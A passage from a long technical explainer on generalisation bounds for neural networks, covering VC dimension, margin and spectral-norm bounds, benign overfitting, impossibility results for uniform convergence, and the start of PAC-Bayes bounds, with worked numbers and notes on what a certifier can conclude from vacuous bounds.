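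There is also a worst-case lower bound on expected risk. If a class can shatter 2n inputs, then for every training method that sees n examples there is a distribution on which some member of the class makes no mistakes, but the trained classifier has an expected risk of at least 25%. Seldin's example of student IDs and birthdays uses the same argument. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this type, for any learning rule, for Transformers trained on written-out chains of reasoning.

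But this means only that every method has some distribution on which it fails. VC dimension has no bearing on which distribution the network will be used on. Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a case of failure by randomising the labels, and the networks failed on the test images. The true labels of the same photographs follow patterns that a network can learn, and when trained on them, small Inception got 86% of the test images right.

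### What changed after the experiment

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), a reply published within a year, compared how networks train on real data and on noise. The networks first learned simple patterns shared by many examples and only then memorised. Some regularisers made it harder to memorise noise without impairing learning on real data. So a network that can memorise its training set doesn't necessarily do so when there are patterns to find. This helped explain good performance on real data, but the VC bound remained vacuous because the networks' capacity hadn't changed.

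Many networks can fit the data perfectly, so research then turned to which of them training picks. A popular answer is that it prefers simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that VC theory links good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of networks, and that they know of no theorem linking it to the simplicity of an individual network. They accept that some newer bounds give meaningful numbers for trained networks, but those bounds are tight only if the problem happens to suit a preference fixed in advance.

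Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, avoid VC dimension. They compare it to the size of a bottle, which doesn't determine how much liquid is in it. Their bound depends on how far the test examples lie from the training examples. On images of handwritten digits, the bound came within 22% of the true test error on average. The architecture-independent version applies only when there are no more training examples than features in each input. Calculating the bound also requires the labels of the test examples, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly.

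When Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021, they changed the title to *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

### What a certifier can do with a vacuous bound

A certifier would be wrong to record a high VC dimension as a hazard, since small Inception and a network that only guesses can have the same dimension. The certifier would also be wrong to approve a network just because VC bounds are known to be loose. If the applicant has to demonstrate safety, a vacuous bound does not do so, and the certifier can withhold approval without having found anything wrong.

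Perfect performance on the training set doesn't guarantee good performance on new data either. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, take the random-label experiment to show that we may learn "nothing at all" about performance on new data from training performance. The training error would still be zero if someone had corrupted half the training labels.

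Testing on fresh data can show the difference. Small Inception misclassified 14.3% of 10,000 test images, so by the test-set bound its risk is at most 15.8% with 99% confidence, provided those images were not used to design or choose the network.

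## Do margins rescue the bound for deep networks?

The random-label experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, and the margin, as used for support vector machines, is a natural basis for them. Theorists have since proved margin bounds for deep networks. Unlike VC dimension, these bounds can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. But for networks used in practice, the bounds on error are far above 100%.

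### Why a raw margin means nothing

A network that sorts images into ten classes computes a score for each class and picks the highest. In this section, an example's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score, so a positive margin means the network classified the example correctly.

This margin is a difference between scores, not a distance, and it is easy to inflate. Doubling every weight and constant in the last layer doubles all ten scores, and so every margin, without changing the class the network picks for any image. Training inflates margins too. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the margins grow, even after the network gets every training example right. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that the weights would then grow without limit if training continued, so their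 size mostly reflects when training stopped.

The margin therefore has to be divided by something that grows with it, as a support vector machine's score is divided by ‖w‖. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet, an image-classification network, on CIFAR10 with true labels and again with random ones. The raw margins had similar distributions, but after they were divided by a measure of each network's complexity, the margins on random labels were clearly smaller.

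### Rademacher complexity

The newer bounds mostly rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. This is in effect the random-label experiment run on the whole class. Each training input gets a label of +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. A function's agreement with these labels is the average of its score times the label, and the best agreement is the highest that any function in the class achieves. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this best agreement over all possible tosses.

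For a function with a single score and a margin γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + (2/γ) × Rademacher complexity + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For linear scores with ‖w‖ at most 1 and inputs within distance R of the origin, the complexity is at most R/√n. The formula then becomes Bartlett and Mendelson's bound for support vector machines.

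The complexity is infinite if the weights can be any size, because the scores can then be arbitrarily large. A useful bound must cover only networks whose weights are no larger than the trained network's, and the difficulty is choosing how to measure their size.

### The spectral bound, term by term

Bartlett and colleagues measure each layer by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Leaving out logarithms and a small term for δ, their theorem states that with high probability

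risk ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + C × (B / (γ√n)) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × K.

Here C is a constant, B is the typical length of an input, and s₁ to s_L are the spectral norms of the L layers. Dividing γ by the product of these norms turns a difference in scores into something like a distance between inputs, like the support vector machine's margin. If we double the last layer's weights, γ and s_L both double and the ratio stays the same. The theorem holds for every γ at once, so we can choose γ after training. A larger γ shrinks the second term but leaves more training examples below the margin.

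The correction factor is K = ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2), where bᵢ measures how far layer i lies from a reference matrix chosen before training. Once the reference is subtracted from the layer's weights, each unit has a list of incoming weights, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of these lists as vectors. A layer that copies 512 numbers unchanged has a spectral norm sᵢ of 1, but its bᵢ is 512 if the reference is zero and 0 if the reference is the copying matrix itself. Bartlett and colleagues recommend the copying matrix as the reference for a ResNet, a network with connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

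The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite list, as the proofs for support vector machines did. For each layer, Bartlett and colleagues list matrices so that every permitted matrix has a near neighbour on the list. Swapping a layer's matrix for its neighbour slightly changes the layer's output, and the later layers can magnify that change by at most the product of their spectral norms. The larger this product is relative to γ, the closer the neighbours must be and the longer the lists become. The logarithm of the number of combinations of listed matrices bounds the Rademacher complexity.

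### How the product grows with depth

Suppose the inputs have length 1, n is 50,000, and every layer has a spectral norm of 2. Suppose too that a typical input doesn't lie in the direction that a layer stretches most, so its length stays about the same from layer to layer and its margin is 1 at any depth. If the references are zero, bᵢ is at least sᵢ, so K is at least L^(3/2). The table gives the resulting minimum of the second term, ignoring C and the logarithms. A value of 1 means 100 percentage points.

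| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Smallest K | Smallest second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 145 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 89 | 419,000 |

The product assumes that some input gets the maximum stretch in every layer, but no training example does. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) avoids the product for this reason. On VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, its compression bound was orders of magnitude smaller than the spectral bound, the smallest of the earlier norm bounds.

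### Bounds that don't depend on size

In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) asked whether a bound needs to depend explicitly on depth. They use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. An earlier bound multiplied the product of these norms by 2^L, where L is the depth, because its proof removes one layer at a time and each ReLU contributes a factor of 2. Golowich and colleagues remove the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end, which turns 2^L into a multiple of L. Some tuning reduces this to about √L.

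They also proved a bound that includes neither depth nor width, provided the product of the norms stays below a fixed limit. It shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many examples, rather than the 100 times as many that a 1/√n bound needs.

Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that the proviso is strong. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product over L layers is still 2^L, and real layers can have much larger norms. The layer that copies 512 numbers has a Frobenius norm of about 23, so five such layers give a product of 5.9 million. For the same five layers, the spectral bound with zero references has a product of 1 and a K of about 5,700.

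A better proof of the same kind is unlikely to remove the product of norms, because Golowich and colleagues proved that a class of networks defined by limits on its layers' norms can have a Rademacher complexity proportional to the product of those limits. They also showed that limits on spectral norms alone can't give a bound independent of the network's size. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) needs the Frobenius norm only for the first layer, but multiplies it by the spectral norms of the other layers. The norm-based bound in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still contains a product of spectral norms.

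### What the bounds come to on trained networks

Norm-based bounds are large even for shallow networks. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) reports a spectral bound of 12,557 for a two-layer network with 400 hidden units, trained on 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), all norm-based bounds are vacuous even for relatively small networks.

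In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) used the path norm to compute a bound for a larger network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Each route through the network from an input to an output has a product, the absolute values of its weights multiplied together, and the path norm is the sum of these products. It is never larger than the corresponding product of layer norms. It also doesn't change when a unit's incoming weights are doubled and its outgoing weights halved, which leaves the network's behaviour the same. The bound was still about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Removing many of the network's weights lowered it by up to 13 orders of magnitude.

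Constants can't explain numbers of this size, and the bounds also get larger as data are added. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on varying numbers of handwritten-digit images. They stopped each run once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so γ was the same throughout. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the spectral bound and a similar one rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as many images, the error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8.

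The bounds rose because the weights grew with n. The product of the spectral norms increased roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancelled the √n in the denominator. The VC bound at least shrinks as data are added, but theorists had replaced its parameter count with norms, which depend on n.

The size of this effect depends on the training method. Nagarajan and Kolter updated the weights after every image in these runs, and the bounds improved with larger batches. Choosing a larger γ did not stop the growth. They also proved that in some settings no bound based on uniform convergence can be tight, which would mean the problem lies in the approach, not just in loose proofs.

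### Why training favours large margins

There was good reason to expect more from margins. A support vector machine is designed to find the boundary with the widest margin. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, only adjusts the weights repeatedly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, yet it does something similar. Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when a flat boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) tends towards the same boundary as the support vector machine.

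Training moves the weights toward the widest-margin direction because of the shape of the loss. An example with a large margin m adds about e^(−m) to the loss and about as much to the gradient. If two examples have margins of 10 and 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 40 and the ratio is about 485 million. Late in training, almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples nearest the boundary, which are the support vectors. But convergence is very slow. The distance from the widest-margin direction shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps.

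Lyu and Li extended the result to many deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its scores by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network without added constants is homogeneous, and the power is its number of layers. Lyu and Li normalise the smallest training margin by dividing it by the parameter vector's length raised to that power. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this normalised margin keeps rising. The direction of the weights tends towards one that meets the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, but several directions may meet them, and the one that training reaches need not have the largest margin.

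This makes large margins more likely but doesn't give a number for the risk. The theorem also applies to a network that has memorised random labels, and even the largest margin available to that network may be small. The spectral bound requires a margin that is large relative to the spectral norms and K, and a large margin relative to the whole parameter vector doesn't guarantee that.

### Ranking networks and bounding their error

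A bound that is far too large can still help compare networks, just as Burges's bounds helped choose a kernel width. Several groups have therefore tested whether norms and margins can predict which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap.

Margin-based measures can distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, which VC dimension cannot do. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG network on subsets of CIFAR10 and divided four different norms by the margin. All four measures were higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference grew as they added training images.

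Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tried to predict the size of the generalisation gap. They trained 216 nine-layer networks and 216 ResNets on CIFAR10, and 324 ResNets on CIFAR100. They estimated each training example's distance from the decision boundary at the input and at three hidden layers, and divided it by the spread of the values at that layer. They then summarised the distances at each of the four layers with five statistics, and fitted a linear formula for the gap to the resulting 20 numbers per network. After an adjustment for the number of statistics, the formula explained 94% of the variation in the gap for the nine-layer networks, 87% for the CIFAR10 ResNets and 97% for the CIFAR100 ResNets. Margins at the output, normalised as in the spectral bound, explained about 72% for the nine-layer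 networks.

These correlations are impressive, but the formula is not a bound, because its estimate can fall below the true gap for a new network. Fitting it also requires the test errors of many other networks. A company could use the formula to shortlist filters, but would still need fresh data to bound the risk of the one it chose.

The ranking also depends heavily on the measure. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) varied seven training and design choices, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, with three values for each. That gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. They trained every network to about the same loss and compared more than 40 measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a measure ranks the networks exactly by their generalisation gaps, −1 if it reverses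 the order, and about 0 if it is unrelated.

| Measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| One over the margin, not normalised | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.48 |

The spectral bound put about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. It did worst on pairs that differed only in depth, with a τ of −0.91, because the bound rises with depth while deeper networks in this collection usually had smaller generalisation gaps. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error, did best of the measures in the table.

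Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) object to such averages because a measure can score well overall and fail completely for one kind of change. They compared pairs of settings that differed in a single choice, discarded pairs whose generalization gaps were too close to tell apart, and looked at each measure's worst result. Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change. Norm-based measures did best when only the learning rate changed, but no measure was reliable for changes of depth or width.

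A norm can also accompany good generalisation without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine bound that contains ‖w‖. Multiplying w by ten after training changes the bound but none of the classifications, so the norm can't determine the risk.

Later work casts doubt on the path norm, often considered the strongest of the norm measures. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) or the learning rate. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, it started at 100,000 or more for the smallest training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as they added data. Dividing the path norm by the margin didn't remove the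 instability, and the test error barely changed. If a certifier accepted a low path norm as evidence of safety, an applicant could lower it by changing the learning rate, and the network would still make about as many mistakes.

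## Are the bounds loose because of the proofs, or because of the approach?

If a bound is 30 orders of magnitude too large, the proof may be wasteful, or the approach may be unable to give a useful bound even with a better proof. Theorists have studied this question mostly in models far simpler than deep networks, where they can calculate the true risk and compare it with the best bound an approach could give.

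### Fitting noise and still predicting well

The hardest models to explain are those that fit noisy data perfectly. If some training labels are randomly wrong, a model with no training errors has memorised the mistakes. Textbooks taught that such a model predicts badly. They described risk as a U-shaped curve that falls as added parameters let the model learn real patterns, then rises as they let it learn accidental ones.

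Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, computed random features of 10,000 images of handwritten digits and trained only the weight given to each feature. The test error followed the U-shaped curve until there were 10,000 features, just enough to fit the data, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. It was lowest with infinitely many features, which amounts to using a Gaussian kernel. Belkin and colleagues call this pattern double descent. The test error of a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units.

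Their explanation is that a model with barely enough features needs extreme weights to fit the data. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm. In an example with ten data points, the scaled norm fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows when memorised noise does no harm. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose one strong feature carries the signal, 20,000 weak features are irrelevant, and there are 200 noisy examples. The examples' weak-feature vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the smallest-norm fit can absorb each example's noise with a small adjustment along that example's vector. A new input's weak-feature vector is almost at right angles to all 200, so the adjustments barely change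 its prediction. They add about 200/20,000, or 1%, of the noise variance to the risk.

For this to work, there must be far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak ones. The weak directions' total variance must also be small enough not to overwhelm the signal. Even then, according to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), the smallest-norm fit generally doesn't approach the best possible risk when the true relationship departs from the assumed linear model.

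### Support vector machines are affected too

Something similar happens to support vector machines, for which theorists developed the classical margin bounds. In *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) proved that with enough features, every training example is very likely to become a support vector. For independent Gaussian features, later work that they cite found that the transition occurs at about 2n ln n features, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 messages, that is about 184,000 features.

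Both classical bounds then become useless. Every example is a support vector, so the bound that divides the number of support vectors by the number of examples is 100%. The margin bound fails because the examples are nearly at right angles to one another. The widest-margin boundary is equally far from all of them, at a distance of about R/√n, so (R/γ)² is about n. Hsu and colleagues show that the margin bound is at least 50% even without its constants and logarithms. Bounds that use the whole distribution of margins are no better, since every example has the same margin.

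The support vector machine may still predict well. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) studies a family of distributions in which some features vary more than the rest, and finds exactly when the test error of the smallest-norm fit tends to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. Once every example is a support vector, that fit and the support vector machine are the same classifier. A parameter q controls how evenly the variance is spread across the features. In a typical case with n² features, the support vector machine's error tends to zero for every q below 1, but margin bounds show this only for q below ½.

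### A failure that no choice of class can repair

Those examples show only that particular formulas fail. Nagarajan and Kolter built a linear classifier for which no bound based on uniform convergence works, even one that covers only the classifiers training produces.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2u for inputs labelled +1 and −2u for inputs labelled −1, where u is a vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training inputs. The noise part is a D-dimensional Gaussian vector with a squared length of about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. The signal part of the weights is then 2nu, and the noise part is the sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

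Suppose n is 10,000 and D is 10 million. The table shows how much each part contributes to an input's score, with positive values favouring the correct class.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and misclassifies only about 4 new inputs in 100,000. But if we reverse the sign of each training example's noise part and keep the labels, it misclassifies every one. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this reversed set was as likely to be drawn as the original.

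The reversed set prevents uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. A uniform bound may fail on a share δ of training sets, but on all the others it has to hold for every classifier in the class. Suppose we choose which training sets to exclude and make the class as small as possible, keeping only the classifiers that training produces from the rest. If δ is at most ¼, then at least half the time neither the training set nor its reversal is excluded. The classifier trained on such a set has a risk near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed set. The bound must cover that difference, so it has to be close to 100 percentage points, although the true gap is 0.004 points.

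The margin bound for support vector machines gives an allowance of about 190 points here. The proof could be loose, but no two-sided uniform bound on the difference can get much below 100 points.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell steadily as they added training examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally likely training set. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data.

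### The error is in the harmless direction

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that Nagarajan and Kolter's construction shows a good classifier doing badly on an unlucky sample. A guarantee of low risk has to exclude the opposite case, in which a bad classifier does well on its training data. The construction therefore doesn't rule out a bound that excludes only this second case. Such a bound would hold trivially for the pruned class, because every classifier in it has low risk, but proving this requires knowing the distribution.

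Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques are two-sided. They argue that PAC-Bayes bounds are two-sided too, although theorists usually state them in one direction. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit regulariser, such as weight decay.

### Two repairs

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second model closely related to the trained one. The trained model's generalisation gap is the sum of three terms: the difference between the two models' risks, the difference between their training errors, and the surrogate's generalisation gap. Uniform convergence has to bound only the last term.

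In one of their examples, inputs have, say, 100 bits, and the classifier errs only on the opposites of its training inputs, meaning those inputs with every bit flipped. With 10,000 training examples, it can be wrong on at most 10,000 of the 2^100 possible inputs, so its risk is negligible. But the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the training set itself, and the classifier gets almost all of it wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of each training input at random. Its average risk is the same, but its errors are no longer tied to the exact opposites of the original training inputs. Their formula bounds the original classifier's expected gap at 14 percentage points when 20 bits are redrawn, and at 0.013 points when 30 are.

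For linear regression, their surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the same data with the noise removed from the labels. After Alexander Tsigler found an error, they restricted this result to the conditions in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. The surrogate helps explain why the original model predicts well, but a company can't compute it because nobody has the noise-free labels.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead require the bound to hold only for models with zero training error. This avoids the problem with reversed sets, because a classifier that gets the whole reversed set wrong does not have zero training error on it. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they proved that with high probability every model that fits the training data exactly and has a norm of at most B satisfies

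risk ≤ (1 + β) × B² × (mean squared length of an input) / n,

where β shrinks as n grows. The bound needs to be this precise. Any model's risk is at least the noise variance, so when the training error is zero the gap is at least that large too. In one of their illustrations the noise variance is ½ and always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, so a bound twice as large as the best possible risk would be vacuous. Under the benign conditions, the norm needed to absorb the noise is just small enough for a refined version of the formula to approach the noise variance as n grows.

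This shows that a norm can explain benign overfitting, but the theorem is far from a practical guarantee. Its proof includes a constant that may be as large as 66. With that value, one strong feature and 99% confidence, the theorem applies only when there are at least about 43,000 examples, and at that point β is 1, which doubles the bound. Koehler and colleagues expect a version to hold for non-Gaussian data, but describe deep networks as a remaining challenge. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that earlier results, including those of Negrea and colleagues, are similarly limited because they require either a surrogate or a restricted setting.

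### What the trained model doesn't reveal

Bartlett and Long also proved an impossibility result that doesn't depend on uniform convergence. It applies to any bound on excess risk (the risk above the best possible) that uses only the trained model, the number of examples and the confidence level. The bound must hold for a broad set of distributions and must not worsen sharply as data are added. For some ordinary distributions, the excess risk of the smallest-norm linear fit tends to zero, but for most sample sizes any such bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

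The proof compares two situations. In the first, every input is new, and overfitting is benign. In the second, inputs come from a fixed pool only a constant factor larger than the training set, so many training inputs recur at test time. The model predicts badly on these because it has memorised their noisy training labels, and the new labels have different noise. Some inputs in the second situation also repeat within the training data, but the smallest-norm fit depends only on the average label for each distinct input, and after this averaging the training sets in the two situations look statistically the same. The same models therefore arise in both, so a bound large enough for the second is too large for the first.

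This doesn't contradict Koehler and colleagues. As they point out, their bound uses the fact that the training error is zero, which Bartlett and Long's class of bounds cannot use.

### Adding the training data

Including the training data in the calculation doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that, for an overparameterised class, no formula based on the model and its training data can be close to the true risk for every training method and every distribution.

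Seldin's example of student IDs and birthdays illustrates why. Suppose the learner outputs an assignment that fits the half of the students it has seen. Its risk is zero if it had a fixed guess that happened to be correct for everyone, and about 25% if it filled in the unseen half arbitrarily. The assignment and the training data can be identical in the two cases, so any estimate computed from them is at least 12.5 percentage points off in one case. A valid upper bound has to allow for the 25%, so it is loose when the risk is zero.

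The theorem generalises this to any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. An estimate must be off by at least about 12.5 points either in roughly half of the cases where a simple learner is exactly right, or in roughly half of all combinations of learner and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers most of the VC, norm and sharpness bounds for large networks, though they acknowledge others may disagree. It doesn't show that any specific bound is loose for a specific network and dataset.

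### Adding the training method

A formula could also account for the training method. The main technique is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss changes when one training example is removed or replaced. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes it as probably the only other widely used way to prove generalisation bounds, and notes that it can work where uniform convergence does not.

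The stability of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier depends on the test input. Replacing one of its 10,000 training examples typically changes a new input's score by about 0.01, which hardly matters when the score is about 4. But the score of the removed example's reversed copy jumps from about −28 to about 4, so an input that was misclassified is now classified correctly. Uniform stability is measured on the worst possible test input, so it fails here too. Stability averaged over fresh inputs gives the right answer but depends on the unknown distribution.

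*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports that computing uniform stability is usually intractable for deep networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which a deep network that fits its data with the smallest possible weights is stable, and bounds its generalisation gap. Using this result would require showing that training had found such a network and that the conditions held.

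Gastpar and colleagues also proved a limit for this approach. Their example uses parity functions, which label a string of d bits by whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of positions is odd. Any two parity functions disagree on half of all strings, so a learner that outputs one has a risk of either 0 or 50%. With fewer than d examples, several parity functions fit the data. A learner that prefers a certain family of them succeeds when the true function belongs to that family. When the true function lies outside the family, a member of the family may still fit the data, and the learner then picks that member and is wrong half the time. Knowing exactly how the learner works doesn't reveal which case has occurred. For deterministic learners of this type with at least six examples, any estimate of the risk has some parity function for which it is off by at least 25 percentage points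 with a probability of 32% or more.

The example is artificial, but neural networks can represent parity functions, and some architectures can learn suitable families of them by gradient descent. More generally, if an overparameterised learner does well on a rich enough family of problems, no bound can be tight for it on every distribution.

### The assumptions that make a tight bound possible

Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to avoid this problem. A theorem can specify the distributions for which its bound is tight, or it can make an assumption about the training method that prevents it from learning families such as those parity functions. They recommend that every new bound for overparameterised models state an assumption of one of these kinds. A company relying on the first kind would have to argue that its messages come from one of the specified distributions, and the parity example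 shows that the training data may not be enough to determine whether they do.

The impossibility results don't apply to tests on fresh labelled data, which Gastpar and colleagues exclude from their definition of a bound. In the birthday example, testing the learner on 17 randomly chosen students with known birthdays would be enough, because a learner with a risk of 25% would get all 17 right less than 1% of the time.

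## Which bounds give meaningful numbers, and for which model?

The impossibility results do not rule out bounds that are tight only on some problems, such as bounds that rely on a preference, fixed in advance, for some models over others. Most bounds that give meaningful numbers for neural networks are of this kind. To make these bounds small, theorists have usually had to compress the network or add noise to its weights, so the bound covers the altered network, not the original.

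### Paying only for the model that training finds

The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the members of the class. Its proof works just as well with unequal shares. Before seeing any messages, the company can give each filter h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow that filter a failure probability of δ × P(h). The chance that any of them fails is still at most δ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each filter with its own share gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every filter h,

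gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Equal weights give the finite-class bound again. With unequal weights, the class can be countably infinite, and the allowance depends only on the weight of the filter that training chose.

A file format provides suitable weights. Suppose it stores each filter as a string of bits, and no filter's string is the beginning of another's. The probability that fair coin tosses produce a particular string of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). No run of tosses can begin with two filters' strings, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the weights P(h). Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69ℓ, so the bound depends on the length of the compressed file.

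Suppose the company's filter is a network with a million parameters. The table shows the allowance in percentage points for different file sizes, with δ = 0.01.

| Size of the file | 50,000 messages | 5 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 megabytes (32 bits per parameter) | 1,489 | 149 |
| 5 kilobytes | 53 | 5.3 |
| 2 kilobytes | 33 | 3.3 |
| 500 bytes | 17 | 1.7 |

If the two-kilobyte filter makes no mistakes on the 50,000 training messages, the tighter formula for perfect classifiers limits its risk to 22%. An allowance of one percentage point with the same number of messages would require a file of at most 7 bits, which can distinguish only 128 filters.

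The company has to choose the file format before it sees the data. The bound applies to the filter that comes out of the compressed file, so any mistakes that compression introduces count towards the training error. But the company can find its filter by any method, including searching with a huge network, because the bound depends on the size of the compressed file, not the size of the network.

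### A random choice among models

A network usually works almost as well after small changes to its weights, so a file that records every weight to many digits contains detail that makes no difference. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Langford used for support vector machines, avoid paying for that detail. They cover a filter that draws its weights afresh for each message from a distribution Q, the posterior, which the company may choose after seeing the data. It must fix another distribution, the prior P, beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

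average risk ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over those models. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models to which P gave little probability. If Q always picks the same model from a list, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the formula is almost the same as the weighted bound.

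The proof starts with a single fixed model, for which the average of e^(2n × gap²) over training sets is at most 2√n. Since the prior P doesn't depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over models drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P for the actual training set is therefore at most 2√n/δ. A standard inequality then shows that the average of 2n × gap² over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

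The reduction in bits is easiest to see for one weight. Suppose its prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the weight to 1. A posterior centred there with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a KL divergence from the prior of about 10 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 3.3 bits. If the weight's value doesn't affect the network's performance, the posterior can equal the prior and the divergence is zero.

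### The first numbers for overparameterised networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believe were the first meaningful bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

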